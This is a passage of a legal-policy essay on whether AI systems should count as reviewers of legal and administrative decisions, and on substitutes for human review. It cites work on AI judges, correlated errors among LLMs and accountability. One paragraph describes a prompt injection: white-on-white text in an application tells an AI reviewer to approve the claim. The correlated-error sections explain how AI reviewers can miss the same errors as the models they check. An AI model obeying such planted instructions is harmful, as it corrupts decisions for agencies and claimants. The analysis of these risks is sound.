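A minimum time per case would rule out reviews too short to have involved any thought, such as the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on a refusal or the 39 seconds in which a Utah judge approved the iPhone warrant. But meeting the minimum would be weak evidence of judgment. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by many points. In the dermatology study, doctors had to rate every cited text before they could change their answer, and they still gave up correct answers. An official can also open a file, wait until the minimum time has passed and sign. To learn whether the extra minutes help, an agency would have to plant errors before and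 after setting the minimum and compare how many its staff catch.

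## Should an AI ever count as the reviewer?

People who review with AI often accept its mistakes and sometimes reject its correct advice, so some legal scholars question whether the law should require a human reviewer at all. The argument for accepting an AI instead is that review exists to catch errors and an AI catches more of them than a person does. Critics dispute both premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.

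### The case for a machine judge

Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that judges should be evaluated by whether their opinions are sound, not by how they produced them. In his proposed test, a program and about ten average human performers complete the same tasks, and experts rate the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because that is who it would replace.

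Volokh would have raters, perhaps retired judges, decide whether an opinion applying the law persuades them. To test fact-finding, he would use cases where the organisers already know the truth.

A program that passed would begin by drafting opinions for judges. If the judges almost never had to correct its drafts, it could start deciding cases itself, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making them a partner. Volokh accepts that American constitutions would need amending first, and suggests that businesses could try AI arbitration in the meantime. Some courts have since begun using LLMs to draft opinions.

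Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, adds an argument from predictability. Kieffaber imagines a country where human legislators write the laws and a state-run LLM applies them. The model can also give a ruling before anyone acts. Kieffaber thinks that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this. Advance rulings would help a claimant who wants to know which documents to send, but they would also help a police officer who keeps rewording an affidavit until it passes.

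### Is review only about catching errors?

An AI should sometimes count as the reviewer. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer, so residents with bad pipes gained nothing from having a person choose where to dig.

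Huq finds no support for a general right to a human decision in the need for accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasons or the wider social effects. For example, American due process requires a procedure to have an acceptable error rate across all cases, and a machine may achieve that more easily than a person.

Huq also considers the complaint that machines judge people by statistics. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is away, guesses from that figure that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen actually shows. Huq thinks this difference matters when the law blames someone for a past act, but it does not distinguish humans from machines. An LLM that processes the neurologist's letter in a claimant's file uses evidence about that claimant,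 while a doctor who relies on an average recovery time is guessing from statistics, as the owner did.

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, the person who judges should be someone who could also be judged. A juror who convicts a neighbour, for example, may one day be a defendant. Because of this principle, which they call role-reversibility, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep some decisions for humans even if machines were better by every practical measure. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

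Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if one of those ends is to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never bear, elected representatives who live under the same laws could control the AI's instructions.

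The argument from mercy is harder to answer. When a program shortens one prison sentence in twelve for hardship, it is applying a policy, and no one has forgiven the prisoner. A defender of AI can reply that the prisoner goes home just as early. But the argument applies only to decisions that leave room for mercy, such as sentencing. It gives a patient little reason to want a human to renew a blood pressure prescription, and it doesn't justify relying on human reviewers who sign without considering the person.

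Another objection is that an AI does not reason about the law in the right way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if a program accurately predicted a good judge's rulings, it would do so from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh answers this objection by imagining two machines, Judge Hal, which follows programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. Volokh would prefer Robby if its opinions persuaded experts more often, and points out that human judges often can't say why they reached a decision either.

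Volokh concedes that an AI judge's written reasons may not match the process that produced the ruling. This would be a problem in the European Union, where the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied to a person's data. An organisation could use a program that passes Volokh's test and still be unable to give that explanation.

### Would an AI catch more?

An AI would probably catch more errors in many kinds of case. In the 2024 trial of doctors diagnosing written cases, the LLM alone did much better than the doctors. But researchers could mark those answers because they knew the correct diagnoses. Nobody has a set of correct answers for probable cause, and judges disagree widely about how certain a magistrate must be.

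Volokh's persuasion test is a weak substitute for checking decisions against known correct answers, because an opinion that leaves out a decisive document can persuade any expert who has not read the file. His fact-finding test would work better for claims and applications. An agency could assemble 200 files, each with one document that experts agree is decisive, and count how many of those documents the program and the officials each take into account.

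Promoting an AI from drafting decisions to making them because judges rarely correct its drafts has a similar weakness. Judges who had stopped reading the drafts would also almost never correct them, so a low correction rate is weak evidence that the drafts are sound unless the agency tests the judges with planted errors.

The answer also depends on which human reviewers the program is compared with. An official who has two minutes for a 300-page file can read about one page, and almost any current model would do better. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that start from how bad human decisions are, because such arguments neglect the emotional and moral side of deciding about people. A fairer comparison would give the official enough time to do the job. An agency can answer that no government will pay for ten hours per file, so the real choice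 is between the program and the hurried official. If so, the case for AI depends partly on a budget that the legislature could change.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The new right would require, at a minimum, sound training data and performance that meets industry standards, and would exclude decisions with an ethical element. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses Huq's article and describes the aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This approach works best for decisions that later events can confirm, such as predictions about pipes.

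Volokh's main practical worry is that people will hack an AI judge or exploit its glitches. For instance, an applicant could add an instruction to the application, in white text on a white page, telling the reviewer to approve the claim. A human reader wouldn't see it, but a model might follow it, and if it did, the trick would work in every office that used the same model.

### When the reviewer repeats the first model's mistakes

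A second opinion is useful to the extent that it makes mistakes on different cases from the first. In an invented example, one model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A second model reviews them all, and a person correctly settles every case where the two disagree. If the second model repeats 10 per cent of the first model's errors, 10 decisions remain wrong, compared with 60 if it repeats 60 per cent.

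The second model could be equally accurate in both versions, making 100 mistakes in the 1,000 cases each time. The worse reviewer would look better to a manager, because it would agree with the first model in 920 cases instead of 820.

LLMs do share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. (In the invented example, 60 per cent is instead the chance that the second model errs at all where the first one did.) Models from the same company had more mistakes in common. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which means better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

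Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. The graders gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, especially models from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. If an agency reports that a second model confirmed 97 per cent of its decisions, some of that agreement may therefore come from shared errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

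both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both error rates are 10 per cent, this comes to 1 per cent + (9 per cent × ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The 6 per cent in the invented example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, and inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity by two methods. The average correlation between models from the same family was 0.36 by one method and 0.42 by the other, compared with 0.26 and 0.35 for models from different families. If each model were wrong 10 per cent of the time, these correlations would leave between 3.3 and 4.8 per cent of decisions wrong after review, at least three times as many as with an independent reviewer. The real figure could be higher, since the models judged fixed claims and did not review one another's writing.

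Choosing a second model from a different company made little difference in this study. By one method, both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. By the other method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Adding more AI reviewers does not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine LLMs from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 90.9 per cent of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a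 few of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they may share training and prejudices. But by Kohli's measure, the human raters were equivalent to about four to six independent votes. Differences among human reviewers can also help people who face several decision-makers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some applicants would fail under any sensible ranking, so the models' shared errors explain only part of that gap.

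An agency can make a reviewing model more independent by giving it the original file and withholding the first model's summary and recommendation. It can also test the model for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test can find errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. An agency could separately ask whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit and whether she fails to qualify. This would expose some errors, but not when the model answers both questions wrongly, because its answers would still be consistent with each other.

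### Who answers for the decision?

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, meant to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. When a ruling is wrong, the referee is the one who signed it, but the department chose the software, set the pace and made disagreeing more work than signing.

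Crootof and colleagues list several roles for a human in such a system. A referee with five minutes can take the blame for a ruling but can't do much to correct it.

Crootof and colleagues also show how blaming the human can hide a faulty design. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately. The company had also considered and rejected a warning light to show when the system failed.

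Ben Green (2021) argues that requirements for human oversight make flawed government algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, which lets the agency and its supplier avoid accountability. Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, similarly warns that the vocabulary of AI policy can mislead. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

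Defenders of human oversight can reply that even poor review may prevent harm. It may have done so in Michigan, where fraud accusations proved wrong less often when a person had reviewed them. Public approval can also become a formality, and it happens before any claimant has a complaint. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, since agencies can test their reviewers by planting errors.

A doctor who signs a refusal can lose their licence, but a program can't be penalised this way. This is a good reason to want a human signature if the doctor has time to examine the case. Otherwise, the doctor risks a penalty for mistakes they can't prevent. The law could instead treat the organisation that deploys the AI as the reviewer of record. An AI could then do the reviewing while the organisation remained responsible. This seems acceptable for routine decisions that someone can check against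 later events, such as prescription renewals.

An AI reviewer would not work for search warrants if the police deployed it, so a court would have to choose and control the model. Even then, no official would have understood and accepted the reasons for the search, and *Johnson* arguably requires that an official do so.

### What could replace the human requirement

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has achieved none of its defenders' aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. There are several substitutes, but each preserves only some of what lawmakers wanted from human review.

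| Substitute | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use and scale | The limit on official power that human slowness once provided | Human judgment of each case |
| Outcome audits | Error-catching across the whole system | Correction of errors outside the sample, and a hearing |
| Published override rates | Some public accountability | Any assurance that the overrides were right |
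| Staffing or time minimums | Time for judgment and discretion, and a limit on volume | Much of the saving from AI |
| Liability for the deploying body | Someone to hold responsible | A hearing and independent judgment before the harm |
| Appeal to a person who has not seen the AI's output | A hearing, discretion and independent judgment | Protection for people who do not appeal |

Limits on use and scale suit surveillance best. A statute could let police run a model over private messages only for listed violent crimes, in at most 5,000 accounts and with a court's approval, whether or not an officer reads any messages. Police could not avoid this rule by removing their staff from the process. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* supports part of this approach. It argues that AI enforcement concentrates power in fewer hands, and that courts judging whether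 a police practice is reasonable should consider civilian oversight as well as whether a human is in the loop. But a limit on scale would not protect a single senator whose messages the police want to scan, so the law still needs a rule that protects individuals.

In an outcome audit, people decide a random sample of cases again from the original files. Suppose an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year and auditors find 24 errors in a sample of 400 refusals. The error rate is about 6 per cent, give or take 2 points, or roughly 1,200 wrongful refusals a year. The agency can correct the 24 it has found, but must reopen other cases to find the rest.

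Override rates are easy to publish, but they are as ambiguous as high rates of agreement. If the legislature sets a target, staff can meet it by overriding correct decisions. Override rates become useful if the agency also publishes the share of planted errors that its reviewers caught.

A staffing minimum can limit how many cases an office decides, as well as how quickly. Reviewing 20,000 refusals at 45 minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working full time. An agency would have to hire twice as many reviewers to refuse twice as many claims. Reviewers could still waste the time, as experiments with unhurried doctors suggest.

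Liability gives the organisation a financial reason to fix its system, but only if it expects to pay. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $400 each and 5 per cent of the patients contest the refusal. The insurer pays those 50 patients $20,000 and keeps the $380,000 it owes the others. To remove the profit, a court would have to award each of the 50 about $8,000, twenty times their claim. But American patients in employer health plans can usually recover only the refused benefit.

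An appeal gives the claimant a person to talk to. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. The official who hears the appeal should have the original file and the claimant's objections, but not the AI's summary or recommendation. This keeps the official from simply asking the same model again.

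If 5 per cent of the 20,000 refused claimants appealed and each appeal took three hours, the agency would need 3,000 hours a year. But if 1,200 of the refusals were wrong and those claimants appealed at the same rate, only about 60 of them would get a human hearing. A legislature could make appeals automatic when an agency refuses income or medical care, but hearing all 20,000 cases would take 60,000 hours, and a human would again decide every refusal.
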